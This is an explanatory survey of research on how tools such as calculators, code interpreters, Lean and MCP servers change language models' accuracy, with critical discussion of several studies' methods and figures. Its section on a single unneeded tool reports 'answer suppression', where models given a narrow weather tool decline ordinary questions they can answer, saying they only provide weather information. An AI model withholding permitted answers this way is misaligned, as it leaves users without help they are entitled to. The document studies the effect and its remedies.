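
They define a model's support as the set of complete responses that it could give to a problem x:

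supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.

Language models give almost every string of tokens a tiny probability, so Lin and Xu also use the empirical support, which contains only responses whose probability is at least a threshold ε. The definitions come from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who argued that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among responses that the model could already give, a limit they called an invisible leash.

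Lin and Xu's theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a model with a tool strictly contains that of the same model without it. The proof has two halves. A model with a tool can decline to use it, so it can give every response that the text-only model can (the free-option argument again). To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu imagine a tool called a random oracle, which answers each new query with a random string of m bits and repeats the same string if the query comes again. Suppose a solution y* needs one of these strings. The model with the tool can ask for it, but the text-only model has to guess, so

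p(y* without the tool) = p(y* with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

For m = 20 bits, 2⁻ᵐ is about one in a million. If the threshold lies between the two probabilities, y* is in one support but not the other.

The random oracle makes the second half easy because it holds information that the model cannot work out. In this respect it is more like a search engine than a code interpreter. A code interpreter, like the calculator with the restaurant bill, returns only what a model with unlimited space could work out.

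The first half also has a gap. Suppose the text-only model gives a certain correct response 1% of the time, and the same model with a tool calls it in half of its attempts. The model can still give the text response, but it may now do so only 0.5% of the time, so with the threshold ε at 1% the response drops out of the empirical support. This may not refute the theorem, which needs only one suitable threshold and family of problems, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a model given a tool will keep all its solutions in practice.

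Lin and Xu's second theorem is more relevant to mathematics because it applies when tokens are limited. They count two responses as the same strategy if both carry out the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out within that budget, including everything it sends to the tool and gets back.

Take the question of how many whole numbers n from 1 to 10 million make n² + 1 prime. Given a standard function that tests for primes, the program is one line:

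sum(isprime(n*n + 1) for n in range(1, 10000001))

A program can count how many of the first 10 million positive integers n make n² + 1 prime, and print only the total. A model that checks each case in writing, at only 10 tokens a case, needs 100 million tokens, hundreds of times more than fit in a context window of a few hundred thousand. The model could skip every odd n above 1, because n² + 1 is then even and greater than 2, but the remaining cases would still take about 50 million tokens. A large enough range of n will exceed any fixed token budget, while the length of the program hardly changes.

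However, the theorem is about strategies, not answers. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million is also one line, and adding them in writing is also impractical. But a model that uses the formula N(N + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 directly. By Lin and Xu's definition this is a different strategy, so the theorem still holds, but the tool gives the model no advantage. A code interpreter helps most where a problem has no short cut, or none that the model can find. Programs also have limits, since a search through 2¹⁰⁰ cases won't finish even if the program takes few tokens to write.

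### Tests with 256 attempts

To see what a model can reach, Lin and Xu used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Pass@256 is therefore useful for judging whether a model can solve a problem at all, but it is a poor guide to whether a user would get a solution from a single attempt.

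Researchers used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to use a Python interpreter. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of very hard competition problems.

| Test | One attempt, text only (%) | One attempt, with code (%) | 256 attempts, text only (%) | 256 attempts, with code (%) |
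|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

Each year of the AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512 gives better evidence because it has 512 problems. The model with code solved about 79 of them (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Some of those nine failures may be bad luck, but we would also expect failures like these if using a tool made some text solutions rarer.

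The comparison may not isolate the tool's effect. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version in the same way, but they label the text-only model in these results only as "Qwen3 8B". If it was the original model, some of the gain on a single attempt comes from the extra training. This is less of a concern at 256 attempts, because earlier research found that text-only reinforcement learning often lowers a model's score when it has many attempts.

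Lin and Xu found that code helped even with problems that depended mainly on insight. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Code helped most on the problems with high ratings, but it also raised pass@256 by about 9 points on those with the lowest. In one problem, a polygon has m sides of one length and n of another, and its corners lie on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model had to find how many pairs (m, n), with m and n up to 100, make this possible. It first derived an equation in one unknown, then wrote a program to check whether the equation had a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program returned 940, which the model gave as its answer.

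Lin and Xu adjusted a model's training to reward early tool calls. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same, within statistical error.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

The polygon program looked for places where the equation changed sign, so it could have missed a pair for which the equation had two solutions close together. The model got a number without proving that the count was complete. The well-known formula n² + n + 41 shows how relying on computation without proof can go wrong. It gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those 40 cases would suggest that it always does, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41².

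Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this habit and called it tool-induced myopia. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, as judged by a language model. They ran seven models on 1,000 of these problems with and without a code interpreter.

To assess reasoning separately from final answers, the researchers first counted correct answers, then measured the reasoning in only the solutions with correct answers. They did this in three ways. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors. The second measure counted the steps in a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution. For the third, a separate model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps scored each step of a solution.

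| Average over seven models | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Comparisons won | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Step score | 76.7 | 71.1 |

Access to code improved models' answers on the task but worsened their reasoning. Models with code made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. The gap in reasoning between models with and without code also grew with the number of tool calls, although harder problems may lead to both more calls and worse arguments.

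The effect of code varied widely between models. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, but by an average of only 1.3 for the other five models. GPT-5 also preferred these two models' solutions with code, narrowly for o4-mini and clearly for Claude Opus 4, so by that measure the tool didn't make their reasoning worse. But with code, both left out more reference steps and had lower step scores, and people who read some of the solutions found the fault more often in models that used code heavily, including these two.

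None of the three measures is very reliable. A valid proof by a different route counts as missing steps, which may be why even the solutions without code left out 46% of the steps. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini had a higher step score (93.0) than GPT-5 (57.5), although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. If the tool lets a model solve harder problems, the model's reasoning on those problems may also lower its average score. For the manual check, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues picked the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the fault exists, but a sample selected that way can't show how common it is.

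The loss of reasoning can be reduced without removing the interface. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a hint, GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to GPT-4.1's usual solutions with code 52.7% of the time. However, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it got without code. The researchers then trained it on pairs of solutions, one with a full argument and one that relied on code. After training, its accuracy was 27.6% and GPT-5 preferred the trained version in 58.2% of comparisons, though its step score stayed below the score without code.

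How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A thorough search may be enough for an engineer who needs a number, but a mathematician who needs a proof still doesn't have one, even though the output looks like a proof.

### Lean and the mathematical olympiads

A proof assistant checks the argument as well as the answer. In Lean, the proof assistant most widely used in AI research, users write both a theorem and its proof as code. The compiler checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so a calculation of 40 cases doesn't pass as a proof about all numbers. It also flags any gap that the writer has marked as unproven.

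In 2024 Google DeepMind used Lean in AlphaProof, a system that learned by trying to prove large numbers of statements. A language model proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the system trained on the proofs that passed. Lean therefore guided the search as well as checking the result. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. Two mathematicians marked the solutions by the competition's rules and gave them 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

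A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

This comparison between trained-in ability and tool use favours the general models, which had learned to do without Lean or human translators what AlphaProof did with both. The comparison is loose because the problems were different and the field had another year to improve. The general models also lost the benefit of automatic proof checking. Once a problem is correctly stated in Lean, AlphaProof's proof needs no human marker, whereas the reliability of the 2025 proofs depended on the people who checked them.

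### Translation into Lean

A handful of experts can mark six olympiad problems, but major results can take months or years to review. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal frontier model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, and an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include claimed solutions to famous open problems, which mathematicians have not confirmed.

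Lean can check proofs faster than people can read them, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean catches sign errors, but only in proofs that someone has translated into Lean.

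Translation is the weak point of this interface. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, found that about 40% of the statements from one specialised translation model didn't compile. Lean's error messages help with these failures, but they can't show whether a statement that compiles means the same as the original. For example, if a translator declares two quantities as natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, and a false claim about their difference may become true. Lean would then correctly certify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

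Guo and colleagues used two language models to compare the meanings, accepting a translation only if both approved it. In a test on statements with small deliberate changes, the models wrongly approved 8.3% and 9.5% when used separately. Requiring both to approve lowered this to 5.8%, but it also rejected 40% of the correct statements. They then trained a translation model to call both the compiler and this check, and to revise its work until it passed. It did much better than earlier translators, though its automatic scores are partly due to being trained to pass the same check.

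Someone therefore still has to read the theorem's statement, but this is much less work than reading the whole proof. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

### Calculation inside a proof

A Lean proof can follow the right plan and still fail because of one wrong number. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested the effect of giving the numerical work to a symbolic tool, using a very small language model (135 million weights) and 218 generated problems on induction, inequalities and divisibility.

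When the model wrote complete Lean proofs by itself, none of the 218 passed. Yet it had planned 117 of them entirely correctly, and on similar material it predicted 96% of individual tokens. The trouble was that errors accumulate, as they do along any chain of steps. On a smaller set of 20 problems, the model got each number right about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers. If one wrong number ruins a proof and the errors are independent, the chance of success is

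0.79¹⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or less than one proof in 20. One passed.

Zhou and Li also changed numbers at random in 2,617 correct proofs. The formula predicted that 53.0% of the resulting proofs would pass, and 55.8% did, because a few of the numbers could change without causing a failure. This supports the assumption that one wrong number usually makes a proof fail, but not the assumption that errors are independent, because Zhou and Li made the changes independently of one another.

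In the full system, the model only chooses the next operation, from a fixed list, and the values to apply it to. A symbolic engine does the calculation, and fixed templates turn the completed plan into a Lean proof. On the same set of plans, 121 proofs passed when the templates wrote the text, but only 1 passed when the model wrote it, even with the engine supplying the numbers. With a model retrained only to plan, 117 passed.

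All 101 of that model's failures came at the last step of a plan, because of a fault in the interface. To show that x² − 4x + y² − 6y + 17 is never negative, for example, the system removes the square (x − 2)², which leaves y² − 6y + 13, and then (y − 3)², which leaves 4. The last step depends on whether the remainder is zero, one of six listed squares, or something else. But the model received the engine's results one step late, so its classification of the remainder was based on y² − 6y + 13 instead of 4. Zhou and Li kept the same engine but retrained the model with the current result, which raised the number of proofs that passed by 74, to 191.

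They also ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model about 50 times larger that writes complete proofs, and it passed 18. They warn against reading this as a comparison of ability, because DeepSeek-Prover had neither the engine nor the templates. Adding the engine's results to its prompt didn't help (it passed 18, 14 and 13 in three versions). A model may need training with a tool's output before it can use that output.

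SCOPE gains accuracy by limiting the problems it can handle. Its designers generated the test problems to suit its fixed operations, and when they turned to a public library of 132,378 usable problems, only 48,106 fitted the system, even with extra operations. An interface this narrow prevents most errors but also cannot express most problems. AlphaProof had a wider interface, since it could write any step that Lean accepts, and ordinary language is wider still.

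Models have used calculators, code interpreters and Lean for different jobs, and training has reduced the need for some more than others. Toolformer's calculator did arithmetic that a small model could not, but larger models have since learned to do much of it themselves. Interpreters are still useful for running searches too long for a model to write out. Lean helped AlphaProof find proofs, but a year later general models found olympiad proofs without it. Lean's role in verification is harder to replace through training, because a model that checks its own proof may repeat the mistake it made when writing it, whereas Lean's check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

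## One unneeded tool and the questions models stop answering

Researchers tested calculators, code interpreters and Lean on problems suited to those tools. An assistant in everyday use also gets many questions that its tools can't help with, and having a tool might change how well it answers them. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) measured this effect with a single tool and found that some models stop answering most of the questions they could answer without it.

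The researchers wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten fields, with one tool for each. Only one question in each pair needs the tool. The tool for weather and climate looks up current weather. "What is the current weather in Paris?" needs it, but "Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?" doesn't. Language models have generally learned that the answer is the troposphere, and the tool couldn't supply it.

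Six models answered the questions under four conditions. In one, they had the tool and answered questions that need it. In the other three, they answered questions that don't need it, either without the tool, with the tool available, or with the tool available after an earlier exchange in which they had used it. The researchers didn't tell the models whether to use the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each final answer was correct. The table covers only the questions that don't need the tool.

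| Model | Correct with no tool (%) | Correct with the unneeded tool (%) | Correct after an earlier tool call (%) | Called the unneeded tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
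| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0 |

(The last column is for the condition with no earlier call.)

The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The drop varied widely between models and didn't follow size or general ability. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, lost almost nothing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its answers.

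Each model received each question once per condition, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 500 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The large falls are therefore real, but differences of 2 or 3 points may be chance. The judge belongs to the same family as three of the models. This is less of a concern because all three did badly, and any bias in their favour would mean their true losses were larger.

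### Losses without a tool call

At least 46% of the models' wrong answers came without a tool call, so the output of an unneeded call can't have caused them. Flash-Lite called the tool 39 times in 500 questions but got 383 wrong, which means at least 344 of its wrong answers came without a call. Adding up the same minimum for each model gives 507 of all 1,095 wrong answers. The true share is probably higher, since some calls did no harm. Grok, for example, called the tool 80 times and still answered every question correctly.

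Llama, by contrast, called the unneeded tool on 76% of the questions, so needless calls could explain all of its failures. But it also did badly on the questions that require the tool, where it made a call every time and gave the right answer only 35% of the time. Some of its loss may therefore come from a general difficulty in turning tool results into answers.

Context length can't be the problem either, because one tool description adds very little text. Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. When it had the weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The researchers call this answer suppression. Earlier research found that models refused harmless requests because the wording resembled something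 dangerous, but here the only change was the added tool.

The interpretation is plausible, but the scoring doesn't test it directly. The judge recorded only whether an answer was correct, so it scored refusals and wrong answers the same. A count of refusals would have been more convincing than the anemometer example.

The median score across the six models varied widely by field. It was 37% for indefinite integration, where the tool computed definite integrals, 38% for geography, 90% for politics and 91% for measurement. Paturi and colleagues say that the losses were worst where the tool's job was closest to the question. But the measurement tool converts units, which is very close to one of that field's questions, how many metres are in a kilometre. The tool could also have answered this question, which the design was supposed to rule out, so needless calls may have done less damage in measurement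 than elsewhere.

### The effect of an earlier tool call

If a model refuses because it misunderstands what the tool is for, seeing the tool in use might help. In the fourth condition, the user had already asked a question that needed the tool, and the model had called it, received the result and answered. For example, a user might ask for the weather in Paris and then ask which atmospheric layer contains most weather.

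This helped the two models whose scores had fallen most. Llama rose from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 39.0%, while Flash and Pro fell slightly. When the tool became available, the models had stopped answering 1,056 questions correctly. The earlier call restored 410 of those correct answers, but 232 answers that had stayed correct when the tool became available were now wrong.

A small change in a model's total can hide many changes in individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 2.4 points, but it recovered 74 answers and lost 86 others. Paturi and colleagues take such changes as evidence that recent tool use affects what a model will answer. Some may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently on two identical runs. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of Pro's 160 changes came from the earlier call. Llama's gain is much too large to be random.

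### The scope instruction

The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. They told the model that tools are optional and don't limit its general knowledge or the questions it may answer, and that it should use a tool only when a question requires one and otherwise answer directly. The paper calls this a one-sentence instruction, but it is four sentences long.

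| Model | Tool not needed, before (%) | Tool not needed, with instruction (%) | Tool needed, before (%) | Tool needed, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
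| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 83.6 | 35.0 | 87.2 |

The average rose from 63.5% to 88.0% on questions that didn't need the tool, recovering about 70% of the loss. Four of the six models did worse on questions that did need it, though Grok's change is too small to be meaningful.

Paturi and colleagues suggest that the instruction discourages some necessary calls. That fits GPT-OSS, whose tool use on these questions fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. But it doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points while calling the tool about as often as before (98.2%, then 98.6%), or why Llama gained 52 points while calling it almost every time in both cases. The instruction must have changed what these two models did with the tool's results, but Paturi and colleagues don't explain how.

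### How often the tool must be needed

The break-even rule, by which a tool pays when more than l / (g + l) of the tasks need it, shows how much these losses matter. Paturi and colleagues never gave the models the tool questions without the tool, so their results don't provide the gain, g. With an assumed gain of 40 points and the average loss of 34.7, the break-even share is

34.7 / (40 + 34.7) ≈ 46%.

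The tool would therefore be worth including only if nearly half of all requests needed it. With the instruction, the loss is 98.2 − 88.0 = 10.2 points, and the break-even share falls to 10.2 / 50.2, or about 20%.

A developer normally has to choose one model, so the break-even share for each model is more useful than the average. Without the instruction, it is 66% for Flash-Lite and 3% for GPT-OSS. Grok lost nothing, so any gain makes the tool worthwhile. With the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks even at 14% if the gain stays at 40 points. The instruction also lowered its score on tool questions by 8.6 points, and subtracting that from the gain raises the break-even share to 17%.

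These figures probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that were in the tool's field but didn't need the tool. A weather tool may not affect the answer to a request for a soup recipe. If the full loss applies to a quarter of the requests that don't need the tool and the rest are unaffected, the average loss is 8.7 points and the break-even share is 18%, even without the instruction.

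The 40-point gain is also an assumption. For live weather it would be much higher, since a model without the tool can do little better than guess. In other cases it may be close to zero. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with both images and text often did about as well with their tools disabled. Even where a tool call seemed to help, the agent could usually solve the same problem without it.

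### Results for newer models

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, though with tools that suited the questions.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models school word problems with and without a Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem in at least four of eight attempts without the tool. On easy problems, access to the tool lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 98.0% to 86.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly, from 71.0% to 72.8%. With the tool, six frontier models lost an average of 6.8 percentage points on easy problems and gained an average of 29.6 on hard ones.

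Sorting problems into easy and hard by the no-tool score distorts both figures. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set. Some will count as easy because the model got lucky in its eight runs, and its average score on those will be about 61%. In a fresh test it would score about 50% on them, so it would seem to lose 11 points even without a tool. It would also seem to gain about 19 points on the problems that counted as hard. This effect probably explains little of GPT-5.2's loss on easy problems, since a score of 99.3% leaves few borderline cases, but it may explain much of its 5.8-point gain on hard ones.

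GPT-5.2 made only about one call for every ten easy problems. If calls alone caused its 4.3-point loss, more than 40% of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is possible, but some of the loss may have occurred without a call, as it did for Flash-Lite.

The results for GPT-5.5 are more reassuring. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked it to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose, which it did for 32% of the entities. Having the tool available did no measurable harm. However, people commonly use search engines to look up such entities, so GPT-5.5 had little reason to treat the questions as outside the tool's scope. The test doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to the anemometer question with a weather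 tool attached.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when searching improved the answer. This suggests that it often chose badly, but 0.94 overstates what better choices could achieve, because the calculation keeps the better of the two answers to each question, with and without search. Since GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, keeping the better one would raise the average even if searching made no difference.

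### Why models misjudge when to call a tool

Zeng and colleagues blame part of the problem on models misjudging what they know. They estimated each model's knowledge of a problem by running the model on it 1,024 times without tools, then compared this with how often the model called Python. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it could solve more than 90% of the time. On problems it could almost never solve, it often made no call at all.

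Two other studies seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models have the right information but don't act on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on arithmetic with a calculator and on factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models made the wrong choice about whether to use the tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B's wrong choices in arithmetic were mostly needless calls, while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly failures to make necessary ones.

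The researchers then trained a linear probe on the models' internal vectors to predict whether a model needs the tool. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results to make its prediction. It worked fairly well for arithmetic and less well for factual questions. In most cases where a model chose wrongly, the probe had correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool. Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

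Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a stronger signal in six Qwen and Llama models. Their tasks ranged from simple sums to tracing long programs and looking up invented facts. They used a probe to read each model's vectors before the model had written anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time.

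But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The length of a sum is a good clue to whether a small model needs a calculator, so a probe could pick up the length without any representation of the model's own limits. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic. Their probe did worse on factual questions, perhaps because a short factual question can be very hard. They also acknowledge that the need probe's evidence is only correlational. Asking the models directly gave poor results. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no search for any of the 817 factual questions, though it had failed at least once on 28% of them.

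The three studies are compatible once we separate the information inside a model from its behaviour. Zeng and colleagues inferred a misjudgement from tool calls and scores. A model would produce the same results if its vectors contained the right information but it didn't use it when making calls. "Misjudging" therefore fairly describes the behaviour, but doesn't tell us where in the model the fault is.

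Training may explain why the information goes unused. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for correct final answers, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. As in the Translate-R1 experiment, the reward did not penalise needless calls. They then added a small penalty for each call, and another round of training cut tool use by two-thirds, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point. In a 32-billion-weight model, the penalty cut calls by 61% and accuracy rose by about 1 point. Such rewards can explain useless calls but not harmful ones, because a call that makes the answer wrong also loses the reward.

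A general instruction to use tools less is a crude remedy, because it can also stop calls that the model needs. This happened when Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive. For each call saved per task, accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) likewise found that suppressing Qwen3-4B's calls significantly lowered its accuracy on the affected prompts. The scope instruction carries a similar risk, as seen with GPT-OSS.

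Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe to treat each task separately. If it predicted that the model didn't need a tool, they started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, they started the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed one. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, though Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points of accuracy and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. Cheng and colleagues used their probe to force or block calls, which cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices about calling a tool in arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%. They didn't report whether its answers improved.

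Predicting more accurately when a model needs help wouldn't solve everything, because the tool may not be able to give that help. Wu and colleagues could predict from a model's vectors whether it needed help, but they couldn't reliably predict whether calling the tool would improve the answer, which also depends on what the tool returns.

### Withheld answers and lost capability

Most of this research is about the choice to call a tool, and Flash-Lite usually got that right. It avoided the unneeded tool 92% of the time but then failed to answer. It would score well on a test that checks only whether a model avoids irrelevant tools.

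Answer suppression in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro seems to come from a correctable misunderstanding of which questions they may answer. Both answered nearly all the questions without the tool, and with the tool, a few sentences about permission brought them back above 93%. Those sentences probably wouldn't have helped so much if the tool had interfered with the models' ability to recall facts. The evidence is weaker for Flash-Lite, which still got more than a third of the questions wrong with the instruction. It may have needed a clearer instruction, or the tool may also harm its performance in some other way.

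The misreading may be a reasonable guess. Companies often give a narrow tool to an assistant meant to do only one job. An airline, for example, may not want its booking assistant to help with homework. A model trained on such cases could learn to treat a single narrow tool as a sign of a narrow job. If so, the model is guessing because it lacks information about its role, which developers could supply.

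The distinction makes little difference to a user who asks about an anemometer and gets no answer, because the user can't see or change the system prompt. The tool has reduced the system's capability, measured by the share of questions answered correctly, until a developer fixes the problem. The distinction matters more for the general claim about interfaces, because a loss that a few sentences can mostly reverse isn't an unavoidable result of connecting a tool.

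Permission to answer wouldn't fix every loss, though. In the calculator experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini did worse with a calculator than without one. When the researchers replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer, the model scored 82.2%, still below the 90.7% it had reached by reasoning on its own. It was free to answer and had been given the correct answer, so its mistakes must have come from how it handled the tool.

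## Many tools connected through one protocol

In those experiments, researchers gave each assistant one tool. People now connect an assistant to their email, calendar, company database and code at the same time, using tools from several companies. MCP makes this easy because any assistant that supports the protocol can use any tool that supports it. Each added tool may let the assistant do something new, but it may also make the assistant worse at using the others.

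### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP involves three kinds of program. The host is the application the user talks to, and it passes information to and from the language model. A server offers a set of tools, such as one that lists calendar events and one that changes them. For each server, the host creates a client that exchanges messages only with that server.

Suppose a user connects a calendar server and an email server, then asks the assistant to move Friday's meeting to 3 p.m. and tell everyone. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (2026) describes the steps. Each client gets a list of tools from its server, and the host gives the model every tool's name, description and inputs along with the user's request. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, which the host sends to the calendar server through the matching client. Once the result is back, the model can write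 a call to the email tool. For the model, this works just like calling the weather tool. MCP standardises what happens between the host and the servers.

A server can't read the whole conversation or see into other servers, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. This protects the user's data, but anything one tool needs from another has to go through the host, and usually the model too. For example, a calendar server can't give an email server a meeting's new time, so the model has to copy it.

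The shared standard reduces the number of connectors developers have to build. Connecting 10 assistants to 1,000 services could take 10,000 separate connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of 1,010. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

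But the standard doesn't reduce the work of testing tools together. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne contrast MCP with Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent assigns work to four others that write code, run commands, browse the web and read files. If the first agent makes a poor choice, Microsoft's developers can give it examples or change the other agents' tools. When a user adds an MCP server, probably nobody has tested it with that user's model and other servers. Even 1,470 servers can be paired in more than a million ways.

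### Six models with 30 sets of tools

*Help or Hurdle* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), one of the first large tests of MCP, reports that access to tools through the protocol reduced models' performance by an average of 9.5%. The study gave six models 30 sets of tools and tested them on 25 existing datasets, with about 20,000 calls to the models in total.

| Kind of task | Datasets | Average change (%) | Best result (%) | Worst result (%) |
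|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | −1.4 | +3.7 (Mistral-3) | −6.5 (Qwen-2.5) |
| Reasoning | 21 | −10.2 | +4.2 (GPT-4) | −18.6 (Qwen-2.5) |
| Code | 2 | −17.0 | +1.4 (GPT-4) | −48.1 (Qwen-2.5) |

These are relative changes, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as 10%. The overall 9.5% is the plain average of the three task types. The figure for code doesn't match the paper's own scores, which give a fall of about 14%, or 11 percentage points. For example, Qwen-2.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on one set of programming problems and from 0.79 to 0.38 on the other, a loss of about 39% rather than the reported 48%. The loss on code is still large, but it depends heavily on this one model.

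The tools also made the models read far more text. On the knowledge tasks, GPT-4's total input rose from 0.04 million tokens to 0.17 million, and Claude-4's from 0.04 million to 9.46 million. The paper gives the range across models and tasks as 3.25 to 236.5 times, but the first number is the increase divided by the original input, while the second is the new total divided by the original. Calculated the second way, the range is about 4 to 237 times.

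The bigger problem is the choice of tasks. For the knowledge questions, models chose a likely continuation of a video caption or a how-to article, and most of the reasoning questions came from school, university and law exams. Models could answer these without tools, and a web search is little help in finishing a caption. The programming tool that Song and colleagues mention searches the website Stack Overflow, which is much less useful for these problems than running the code. The study therefore mostly measured how connecting tools affects performance on tasks that don't need them. GPT-4's largest gain was on a set of mathematics problems, where its score rose from 0.39 to 0.65. It had plenty of room to improve there, and the tools included the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

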